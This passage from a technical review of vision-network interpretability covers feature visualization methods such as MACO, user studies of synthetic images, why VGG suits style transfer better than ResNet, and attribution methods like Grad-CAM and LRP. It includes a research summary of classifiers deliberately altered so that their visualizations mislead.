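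The excess is a plausible reason why people can't read the images, but depth is a less convincing explanation for the excess. A standard vision transformer has 12 blocks, each with two main steps, so it is about as deep as GoogLeNet, where the method works. Vision transformers also differ from VGG in how they divide the image, combine positions and normalise activations. Separating these causes would require networks that differ in only one of them.

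### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

The method that Fel and colleagues propose, magnitude constrained optimisation or MACO, makes excess high-frequency energy impossible. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, which is the wave's strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. Together they make the complex number re^{iφ}. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

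φ* = arg max over φ of E_τ[ L(τ(F⁻¹(re^{iφ}))) ], where r = E_x[ |F(x)| ]

x* = F⁻¹(re^{iφ*})

In the first line, E_τ averages over random transformations τ, and E_x averages over natural images. The second line converts the best phases into the final image x*.

The optimiser can shift a fine wave sideways but can't make it stronger. It can still draw an edge by aligning the peaks and troughs of many waves at the same place. Fel and colleagues chose this design because experiments have found that people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. The method halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty strength λ. Its only random transformations are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

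MACO also records the gradients during optimisation. Averaging them shows which parts of the image the optimiser changed most, and the program can make the rest transparent. This helps because synthetic images often contain filler that has little effect on the unit.

### How well MACO works

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on three networks, using 500 images per method, each for a different ImageNet class. The plausibility score measures how far a synthetic image is from real images of its class, using a network's internal activations. FID is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. Lower is better for both. The transfer score in the table is the average accuracy of six other classifiers at recognising the intended class.

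| Network | Plausibility: MACO / Fourier | FID: MACO / Fourier | Transfer: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (a vision transformer that accepts different patch sizes) | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNet50V2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

The transfer scores are the most impressive because the six classifiers weren't used to make the images. The other two scores are higher for images that resemble natural ones, and MACO forces its images to have natural magnitudes. All three scores apply only to output classes. Fel and colleagues also show MACO images for channels inside vision transformers, but an inner channel has no agreed set of real images to compare them with.

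Natural-looking images don't necessarily activate the target most strongly. On FlexiViT, removing the transparency, crops and noise from the full MACO method raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less plausible. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, a faithful image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs, which MACO doesn't allow.

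They also ran an experiment with people, using output units from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For some participants, the screen also showed synthetic images of the unit, made with either MACO or the Fourier method. A control group saw none.

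The analysis covered 174 people. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with masked MACO images (those with transparency) as with Fourier images, and 1.9 times as high with unmasked MACO images as with Fourier images. Fourier images were not significantly better than no images. Participants did worst on the vision transformer, and the difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 was not significant.

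Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method doesn't. The study supports MACO's overall advantage, but not the idea that this advantage grows with depth. They compared a statistical model in which the benefit of each method could vary by network with a simpler one in which it couldn't, and the simpler model was marginally better. The result for the vision transformer is also ambiguous, because it includes the control group, who had seen no synthetic images. The researchers placed the squares separately for each network, so the vision transformer's trials may have been harder for everyone.

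*VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until the distribution of activations it produces inside the network matches the distribution for real images. The paper reports that the target network recognised these images more accurately than MACO's, and that participants in two user studies found them easier to interpret. As with generative models, copying the statistics of real photographs makes it harder to know which details come from the unit. The method also needs different settings for different networks. For class units, the final block in DenseNet-121 is weighted 100 times as heavily as each other block, while in ConvNeXt the first block is weighted 10 times as heavily as each other block.

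Other recent work on vision transformers relies less on synthetic images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows people the dataset image, patch and class that most activate a feature. Colin and colleagues used synthetic images only alongside natural exemplars in their 2026 comparison of six vision transformers.

### Vision transformers, part by part

Whether feature visualization works on a vision transformer depends on which part of the network the researcher visualizes. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximised one entry of a layer's vectors, summed over all image patches. They used a total variation penalty, random shifts, colour changes and pixel noise, and ran 400 steps with eight altered copies of the image at each step.

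In a base-sized vision transformer, the keys, queries and values used in attention each have 768 numbers per patch. Images for these numbers consisted mostly of high-frequency patterns, and those from early and late layers looked much alike. The fully connected step expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies the nonlinear function GELU to each number, and compresses the result back to 768. Images for the 3,072 numbers were far clearer and progressed from edges and textures in early layers to objects in late ones, much as in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained images from 38 vision transformers of several designs.

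Their explanation amounts to superposition, with more than 768 features packed into the narrower vectors, especially in deep layers. Images for the inputs to early attention layers still made rough sense, which fits this explanation if early layers store fewer features.

The nonlinear step offers another explanation. Attention depends on the product of a query q and a key k. If a rotation matrix Q turns both of them, then

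(Qq)ᵀ(Qk) = qᵀQᵀQk = qᵀk

so the attention weights don't change. (A layer usually runs several attention calculations in parallel, and the rotation has to stay within one of them.) The next weighted sum can likewise undo a rotation of the values. Nothing in the design of attention therefore favours the 768 axes over mixtures of them, whereas GELU singles out the 3,072 expanded numbers, much as ReLU singles out units. The expanded vector is both wider and nonlinear, so the experiment can't show which property makes its images clearer.

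*Transformer and Mixer Features*, an undated page on a personal website, gives a little evidence that width is not the whole explanation. It shows recognisable patterns for the outputs of vision transformer blocks, where the vectors are narrow again. But it only gives examples and does not measure how many units look clear.

The most contestable step in Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure is the total variation penalty. Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues object to such penalties in general because they remove real edges along with noise. The penalty could therefore account for some of the smoothness of an image from a vision transformer. Fel and colleagues also list this procedure among those that fail on large modern networks, but they didn't include it in their benchmark. Their benchmark results are compatible with Ghiasi and colleagues' success, because they tested visualizations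 of output classes, while Ghiasi and colleagues succeeded with neurons inside the fully connected steps.

Ghiasi and colleagues checked their synthetic images by pairing them with natural exemplars and activation maps. For one unit, the synthetic image looked like gravel, and the best natural exemplar showed a lizard on a gravel road. The activation map showed that the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard.

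This kind of check stops working in the last layer, where activation maps are nearly uniform. The final classifier was right 75.8% of the time on average when applied to a single patch's vector, compared with 84.2% when applied to the usual classification token. By that layer, almost every patch's vector holds information about the whole image, so an activation map can no longer locate a feature.

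Natural exemplars sometimes corrected the impression given by a synthetic image. In a vision transformer trained with CLIP, one unit's synthetic image showed a crowd of people, but the exemplars suggested that the unit responds to many copies of any object. Another synthetic image showed skulls and tombstones, but the exemplars also included zombies and bloody weapons, which suggests a broader theme of death.

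### Why robust networks give cleaner images

An ordinary network can react strongly to changes that people barely notice. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 pixel values. Suppose a unit's activation changes at a rate of only 0.001 with respect to each value. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the activation then raises it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. This shift is almost invisible when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Adversarial attacks use this sensitivity to change a network's answer, and it also lets gradient ascent activate a unit without producing a recognisable object.

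Adversarial training adds changes like these to the training images, which teaches the network not to react to them. Fine noise then raises a unit's activation less, so the optimiser has to produce larger, more visible shapes. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common in robust models for this reason. This also fits the nine-network study's finding that people predicted units' responses better from synthetic images of a robust ResNet-50 than from those of an ordinary one. But adversarial training changes what the network learns, so a clean image of a robust network's unit doesn't explain what the corresponding unit in an ordinary network does.

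### How much synthetic images help people

Two experiments tested the Fourier method on GoogLeNet, where the images look good, so failed optimisation can't explain any weakness the experiments found. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice task that the nine-network study later used. It included natural exemplars only as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat.

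Participants chose the right photograph 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they scored close to chance (50%). When they saw only one strongly activating image, scores fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a natural one. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Units that researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

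The experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but the second replicated the first. The task could also favour natural exemplars, because participants classified natural photographs and could match them to the exemplars by general appearance. The task still seems a fair test of usefulness, because most networks process natural photographs in practice.

Synthetic images have a different advantage, Olah and colleagues argued in 2017, because they can help separate features that usually appear together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two activates a unit. An optimiser doesn't need to draw a face if the unit responds only to eyes.

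Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to activate, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, they covered the 90×90-pixel square that reduced the activation most, and in the other, the square that left the activation highest. Participants then had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the synthetic images help, people who have seen them should know which part of the photograph matters.

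| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the important part | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped participants, but no more than the alternatives did. Always choosing the version that leaves the photograph's main object more visible would have scored 63% without any knowledge of the unit. Two of the people who designed the experiment did little better than the online participants, so lack of effort can't explain the low scores.

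The averages combine very different results for individual units. People found one that responded to a yellow and black pattern easy, but were close to chance on many others. A fixed square is also a crude intervention, as it may cover only part of the relevant feature or several features at once. Synthetic images gave people little extra help in the kind of task where the images should have had an advantage, but given these limitations, the experiment doesn't show that they contain no causal information.

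### Networks built to mislead

A synthetic image can also misrepresent what a unit responds to in a way that studying the image would not reveal. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified GoogLeNet so that a unit responded to one thing in photographs but its synthetic image showed something else.

Their circuit starts with two existing units, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Three further units combine them, with k standing for a large constant:

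B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

With k = 100 and some invented activations, the circuit behaves as follows:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic image of a doughnut | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In photographs, unit A responds to feathers but not doughnuts. Feature visualization starts from noise, which unit E classifies as unnatural, so the gradient reaches only unit D and the optimiser produces an image of a doughnut. E classified 99.5% of unseen images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit a circuit like this, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

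Feature visualizations of a ResNet-50 can be manipulated without a classifier to separate synthetic images from photographs, because synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. In one experiment, added filters stayed at zero for photographs and responded only to extreme activations. All 512 units of one layer then produced nearly the same synthetic image, with no change in accuracy. An adversarially robust ResNet-50 was harder to manipulate this way, because photographs activated some of its units slightly more than synthetic images did. The method still worked after the filters' threshold was adjusted, but accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

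Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately. They are a serious problem for an outside inspector who relies on synthetic images to audit a company's model, but they don't show that these images are misleading for unaltered networks.

### Whether synthetic and natural images take the same path

Geirhos and colleagues therefore designed a test for unaltered networks. If a synthetic image explains how GoogLeNet recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the "cat" output as photographs of cats do. They used output units because the correct meaning of those units is known. At each layer, they compared three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a synthetic image with a photograph of its class.

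For each pair, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. They then rescaled the averages so that photographs of different classes scored 0 and photographs of the same class scored 1:

score = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

For example, if the three correlations are 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, the score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

Through the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the similarity score stayed close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. Photographs from a collection with no ImageNet classes still resembled others of their own class much more closely, so unfamiliar images in general did not cause such a large drop.

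Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The results for the earliest layers are weak evidence for this. Photographs of the same class are hardly more alike in those layers than photographs of different classes, and dividing by such a small difference makes the score unstable. The results for the middle layers matter more, because Olah and colleagues described units there as detecting parts of objects.

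The correlation also covers all of a layer's activations, most of which may have little influence on the "cat" output. A synthetic image could activate the few units that matter in the usual way and still get a low score because the rest differ. Measuring only the units that affect the output would be a stricter test of whether the paths differ. Geirhos and colleagues tested only the Fourier method, and only on output units, so MACO's images, or images of units in earlier layers, might do better.

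Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical results apply to any method that shows only the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, including methods that use natural exemplars. Suppose two units both have an activation of 0 at one end of a range of inputs and 1 at the other. One might stay near 0 until just before the end, while the other jumps to nearly 1 at the start. Halfway along the range, the first is almost inactive and the second almost fully active. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes can't guarantee a correct guess even about whether a new input's activation will be closer to the minimum or the maximum.

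This result concerns guarantees, and people can still do well on typical units, as they did in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. But it suggests that units with simpler responses should be easier to interpret. In GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better on units where the first steps of optimisation changed direction less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and human scores. A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole path, showed no relationship with the scores, so they regard the evidence as preliminary.

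They recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Ghiasi and colleagues did this after noticing that synthetic images from vision transformers had more detailed backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. They hid the main object in ImageNet photographs and measured how often the correct class was among each network's top five predictions. It was for 28–34% of photographs with the vision transformers and 16–20% with the convolutional networks. The vision transformers also did better when only the background was hidden, so they may be less affected by missing information of any kind. Still, the synthetic images had pointed to a real difference between the architectures.

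## Why VGG suits style transfer and ResNet does not

Style transfer redraws one image, usually a photograph, in the style of another, usually a painting. Like feature visualization, it optimises an image using gradients from a trained network, but the image has to reproduce statistics of whole layers rather than strongly activate one unit. The result therefore depends on how much of a painting's look those statistics capture. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge introduced the method in 2015 using VGG-19, and most later work has also used VGG. ResNet classifies photographs more accurately, but people who replaced VGG with it got much worse pictures.

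### The two losses

Let F be a layer's activations, arranged as a table with one row for each of its D channels and one column for each of its M positions. The content loss compares the new image x with the photograph c, entry by entry:

L_content = ½ ‖F(x) − F(c)‖²

It is small only if the same features appear in the same places. The style loss ignores places. For every pair of channels i and j, the program multiplies their activations at each position k and adds up the results, which gives the Gram matrix:

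G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

An entry is large when two channels are often strongly active at the same positions. The style loss compares the Gram matrices of the new image and the painting s, and adds up the differences over several layers:

L_style = Σ_layers ‖G(x) − G(s)‖² / (4D²M²)

The optimiser then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, usually starting from the photograph.

Suppose a layer has one channel for blue and one for curved strokes, and only four positions.

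| Image | Blue | Curves | Blue × blue | Blue × curves | Curves × curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Same features, moved | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Blue and curves apart | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The second image matches the painting's style perfectly, though the content loss between them would be 10. The third has as much blue and as many curves as the painting, but never in the same place. The blue × curves entry appears twice in the matrix and differs from the painting's by 4 each time, so the style loss is (16 + 16)/(4 × 2² × 4²), or 0.125.

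Neither the content loss nor the style loss depends on features aligning with single units. If a rotation Q mixes the channels, each Gram matrix G becomes QGQᵀ, and the distance between two Gram matrices stays the same. Poor basis alignment in the layers used to compute the losses therefore can't explain ResNet's trouble with style transfer, whatever the rotation experiments found about its single units.

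### Taking ResNet apart

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, looked for the part of ResNet that causes the problem. They read five layers from each network and changed ResNet-50 step by step:

1. VGG-19 worked well with pretrained weights and about as well with random ones.
2. A pretrained ResNet-50 transferred mostly simple colour patterns and gave noisier images. With random weights, it failed altogether.
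3. Removing all the residual connections from the random ResNet brought it close to the random VGG.
4. They then replaced the large 7×7 filters at the start with 3×3 ones, used simpler blocks, and added max-pooling between stages. The images came slightly closer to VGG's.
5. Putting residual connections back into this VGG-like network gave the worst images of all.

They also varied the depth, the number of channels and the use of batch normalisation, and concluded that the residual connections were the main cause. Taking a component out and then putting it back is a good design, but at this stage the researchers had only judged example pictures by eye. The altered networks also had random weights, so the experiment shows an effect of ResNet's architecture but provides little evidence about the features that a trained ResNet learns.

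### How shortcuts could produce peaks

A ResNet block computes ReLU(R + F), where F is the block's input and R is the output of its own layers. The input has usually passed through a ReLU, so it can't be negative. If a channel starts at 5 and the next three blocks add 2, 1 and 2, it reaches 10. Only a large negative R can bring it down much, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a block can't easily produce one without pushing other channels up. In a plain network, each layer computes new values, so a high value isn't automatically carried forward.

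To measure how peaked the activations are, they convert a layer's N activations a into proportions p that sum to one, and calculate the entropy as a share of its maximum:

p_i = e^{a_i} / Σ_j e^{a_j}

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i / log N

Four equal activations have an entropy of 1, while the activations (10, 1, 1, 1) have an entropy of about 0.003. Across ten paintings, the largest activations rose and the entropy fell with depth in the random networks with shortcuts, while entropy stayed high and fairly constant in those without.

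Peaks matter because the Gram matrix multiplies activations together and the style loss then squares the differences. The next table uses two channels at one position and leaves out the constant in the style loss.

| Painting | New image | Mistake | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (9, 1) | First channel 10% too weak | 363 |
| (10, 1) | (10, 0) | Second channel missing | 201 |
| (1, 1) | (0.9, 1) | First channel 10% too weak | 0.056 |
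| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Second channel missing | 3 |

Leaving out the weaker pattern completely adds less to the loss than a small error in the stronger one when activations are peaked, but more than 50 times as much when they are even. An optimiser working from a peaked layer will therefore copy a few dominant patterns and may miss the rest, including brush strokes, which depend on the deeper layers.

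Moving the shortcut to a point before the ReLU should reduce activations' tendency to grow. When Wang and colleagues tried this, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62%, so they kept the original architecture and changed the losses instead.

### Smoothing the activations

Their fix, Stylization With Activation smoothinG (SWAG), replaces each activation with its proportion p before calculating the content and style losses. They showed pairs of images to crowd workers, 30 for each comparison, and asked which looked more like the painting. The table gives the share who chose the smoothed version, first against the same network without smoothing and then against an ordinary VGG with random or pretrained weights to match the smoothed network's.

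| Network | Against itself, pretrained | Against itself, random | Against VGG, pretrained | Against VGG, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 83.0% | 84.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% | 62.7% | 74.7% |
| VGG | 51.7% | 55.7% | – | – |

Smoothing significantly improved every network except VGG, and the other three then beat ordinary VGG. However, the workers judged only how closely the new image resembled the painting, not how well it preserved the photograph.

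Smoothing helps, but the explanation for why it helps does not fit all the evidence. Inception-v3 gained from smoothing even though it has no residual connections. Wang and colleagues count it among the networks with shortcuts, but its parallel branches keep separate channels, as GoogLeNet's do. SWAG also does not always flatten peaks. Its softmax converts activations of 10 and 1 into proportions with a ratio of about 8,000 to 1, up from 10 to 1.

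Simpler fixes also work. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, tried four fixes on ResNet: the SWAG formula, two other functions that compress large values, and multiplying every activation by 0.001. They compared the results by eye and found them similar. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that multiplying by a small constant was enough.

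This is a problem for the explanation based on peaks, because multiplying by a constant leaves the ratios between activations unchanged. In the example above, both errors for the peaked painting would shrink by the same factor, and the optimiser would still get a lower loss by losing the weaker channel. The entropy rises only because it depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing (10, 1, 1, 1) by 10 raises its entropy from 0.003 to 0.93, although the first value is still ten times the others. A rotation could also raise the entropy by spreading a peak over many channels, without changing the original style loss.

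Multiplying a layer's activations by a constant does change the balance between the losses. A constant of 0.001 makes the layer's content loss a million times smaller and its style loss a trillion times smaller. Li, Cao and colleagues gave the style loss a weight of a trillion, which cancels its reduction but leaves the content loss a million times smaller than before. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the painting more weight relative to the photograph. This can't explain all of the benefit, since SWAG also produced more varied textures in a test that used no photograph. In that test, rescaling might have helped by changing the balance between early and late layers. Separating these possibilities would require comparing smoothed and unsmoothed networks after tuning the loss weights for each.

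### Results from other networks

Three years before SWAG, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, reported good style transfer from a network outside the VGG family, which they don't name. They kept the same losses but optimised the image's Fourier coefficients, as in feature visualization, because optimising its pixels hadn't given attractive results with that network. They suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks make the image harder to optimise. They also listed two explanations from others: VGG's large size lets it keep information that other networks discard, or other networks lose spatial detail by shrinking the image too aggressively.

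One successful network doesn't settle which of these is right, and their program also applied random transformations, which not all style transfer programs do. But it shows that some of VGG's advantage comes from the optimisation procedure. Adversarial training, which gives cleaner synthetic images, had also improved ResNet's style transfer in earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues doubted that robustness to adversarial attacks was the underlying cause of VGG's advantage, because a VGG with random weights, which has learned nothing, still works.

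*Is Bigger Always Better?* (An, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest comparison, testing 28 architectures with Gatys's original method on 1,092 pairs of photographs and paintings. Judging by eye, the researchers put nine networks ahead of the rest: four versions of VGG, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. They then asked people to rank images from five of these. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 2.88 for GoogLeNet, 2.91 for MobileNetV2, 2.95 for Inception-v3, 2.99 for VGG-19 and 3.06 for ResNet-34. None was clearly ahead, and GoogLeNet needs less than a tenth of VGG-19's computation.

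The user study was probably much smaller than it appears. The paper reports 2,072 rankings and a count of first places for each network, but each count is exactly 140 times the network's average rank. The counts look like sums of ranks from about 140 responses. With that few responses, a difference of less than about 0.4 between two average ranks could easily be chance. The study is good evidence that GoogLeNet comes close to VGG-19, but not that the two are equal.

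ResNet-34's good results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule against shortcuts. It has as many residual blocks as ResNet-50 and, like ResNet-50, applies a ReLU after each addition. Its narrower block outputs might explain the difference, or training might reduce the peaks that appear in random networks, but neither study tested these explanations. MobileNetV2 is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' account because no ReLU follows its additions, so a channel's values can fall as easily as they rise.

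An and colleagues also found that some of GoogLeNet's channels were zero for every image they tried. Such channels add nothing to the Gram matrix, and removing them cut the network's size by about half with little effect on the pictures. VGG had fewer zero channels. They suggest that each VGG channel has to carry more information because VGG has no residual connections, but GoogLeNet has none either.

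VGG is still the usual choice despite these results. *Style Transfer* (2025), a survey, describes losses computed with a fixed VGG-19, and *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* (2026) uses VGG-16 and Gram matrices. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), Deng, Ioannou and colleagues collected 34,608 votes on images from 12 methods, including ChatGPT and two systems published in 2025. Gatys's original method had the highest average score for overall preference, though its results varied widely from one pair of images to another.

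### Differences between VGG's own layers

Even with VGG, the result depends on which layers the program reads. Li, Tu and Xu (2018), in *Computational Decomposition of Style for Controllable and Enhanced Style Transfer*, tried every activation layer in VGG-19, which has five stages, and found the first layer of the fourth stage the most suitable. Li, Cao and colleagues took their content loss from that same layer because the next one preserved the photograph's content but lost fine detail.

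The best layer for making pictures may not be the one whose Gram matrices best match human categories. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) calculated Gram matrices for 5,640 texture photographs at five depths in 12 networks. It then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices and compared these groups with 47 classes based on human descriptions, such as "striped" and "scaly". For most networks, the match improved with depth and was best in the last layer tested. Even the best layers captured only about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the human classes, so a Gram matrix leaves out much of what people mean by a texture.

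*A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues, 2023) used 14 architectures to measure differences between images in related tasks such as sharpening low-resolution pictures. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of architecture. VGG networks without batch normalisation did best. Versions of VGG with batch normalisation also lack shortcuts, so the absence of shortcuts can't fully explain VGG's lead in these tasks.

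### Poor pictures from meaningful features

A shortcut can make one method of interpreting a layer work badly without making the layer's features less meaningful. The addition that lets large values build up also lets a channel keep its meaning from block to block. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) found the natural images that most strongly activated channels of a pretrained ResNet-50, and followed each channel through successive blocks. Many channels became more specific. One channel's top nine images included one tandem bicycle after the first block of a stage, six after the second and nine after the third. They chose this example because it was interesting, but they saw similar refinement in four channels picked at random from the same stage.

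Low entropy is also a poor guide to whether a network's measure of image similarity matches people's judgments. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested how often networks matched people's choices of which of two distorted images was closer to an original. Removing the shortcuts from ResNets raised their entropy but didn't improve the match.

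VGG's advantage also extends to style measures other than Gram matrices. Deng and colleagues trained small added networks to predict people's judgements of style from the averages and spreads of a fixed network's channels. Of the fixed networks they tried, which included ResNets and vision transformers, the 11-layer VGG agreed best with people overall. For methods left out of training, its style predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.714 with human judgements.

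Very large activations are a problem in vision transformers too. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found extreme outliers in the activations of three vision transformers and capped them at the 95th percentile before comparing the networks. VGG-19's activations were stable enough to use without capping. After capping, the transformers were better than VGG-19 at predicting how well people could tell textures apart.

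## Attribution methods and the network structure they assume

Attribution methods score the parts of an input. Researchers designed most of them for convolutional networks, and each relies on some part of the network's structure, such as a pooling step, a particular nonlinear function or a spatial grid. If a network lacks that structure, the method may be undefined, or it may still produce a plausible heat map that no longer measures what it should.

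### Gradient maps

The simplest method calculates the gradient of the class score S with respect to every pixel, ∂S/∂x. It works on almost any architecture, but some of the speckle in the resulting map comes from the network's layout rather than the photograph. Strided convolutions can make the gradient alternate from pixel to pixel, as they can in feature visualization. Max-pooling adds another pattern because the gradient reaches only the position with the largest value in each square and is zero at the others.

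SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients for many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients averages them along a path from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real image x:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the baseline.

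### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) needs a network that averages each final activation map to one number and feeds these averages straight into the classifier. Let Aᵏ be the map of channel k, with Z positions, and let wₖ be the channel's weight for the class. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ )

The term in the last brackets is the exact contribution of position (i, j), and CAM displays these contributions as a heat map. GoogLeNet and ResNet have the required structure. VGG and AlexNet have several fully connected layers after the last activation maps, so they have no single weight wₖ to use.

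Grad-CAM removes this restriction by using average gradients as the weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

In a network with average pooling, every gradient for channel k equals wₖ/Z, so the result differs from the CAM map only in its scale and the final ReLU, which removes evidence against the class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

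In other networks, the gradients can differ between positions, and averaging them can be misleading. Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid.

| Position | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient, both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, −1 | 0, −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Top right | 2, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1 | 3, −1 | 0 | −3 |
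| Bottom right | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradients are 0.5 and −1, so Grad-CAM gives 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 2 at the top left. It gives zero everywhere else, after the ReLU sets the −3 to zero. But the gradient at the top left is negative, so the activation there counts against the class, and only the top right supports it.

A variant called HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying activations and gradients position by position, as in the last column. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on ConvNeXt, which averages over positions before its classifier. The two methods had almost identical scores on every measure, as the formula predicts for such a network.

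Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, which gives a 14×14 map on VGG. A companion paper, *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), justifies this choice on the grounds that late layers should offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its channels detect simpler features and its gradients have passed back through more nonlinear steps. A channel for vertical stripes might support "zebra" on the animal and count against it on a fence, and a single average weight can't capture both effects.

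To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers rearrange the patch tokens into a grid, which is 14×14 for 16-pixel patches. The classifier uses only the classification token, so after the last layer the patch tokens can no longer affect the score. Their gradients there are zero, and Grad-CAM would return a blank map. Researchers therefore usually take the patch tokens from just before the last block's attention step, where they can still affect the classification token.

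### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero. The resulting maps are much cleaner than plain gradient maps. The rule depends on ReLU's sharp division between active and inactive units, so it has no direct equivalent for the smoother GELU function in vision transformers.

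Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and received contributions of 6, 2 and −4, which add up to 4. Its inputs then get 6, 2 and −4. A popular variant counts only positive contributions and gives the same inputs 3, 1 and 0.

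These rules cover weighted sums, and every other kind of layer needs its own:

- At a residual connection, a rule has to divide the relevance between the shortcut and the block's own layers.
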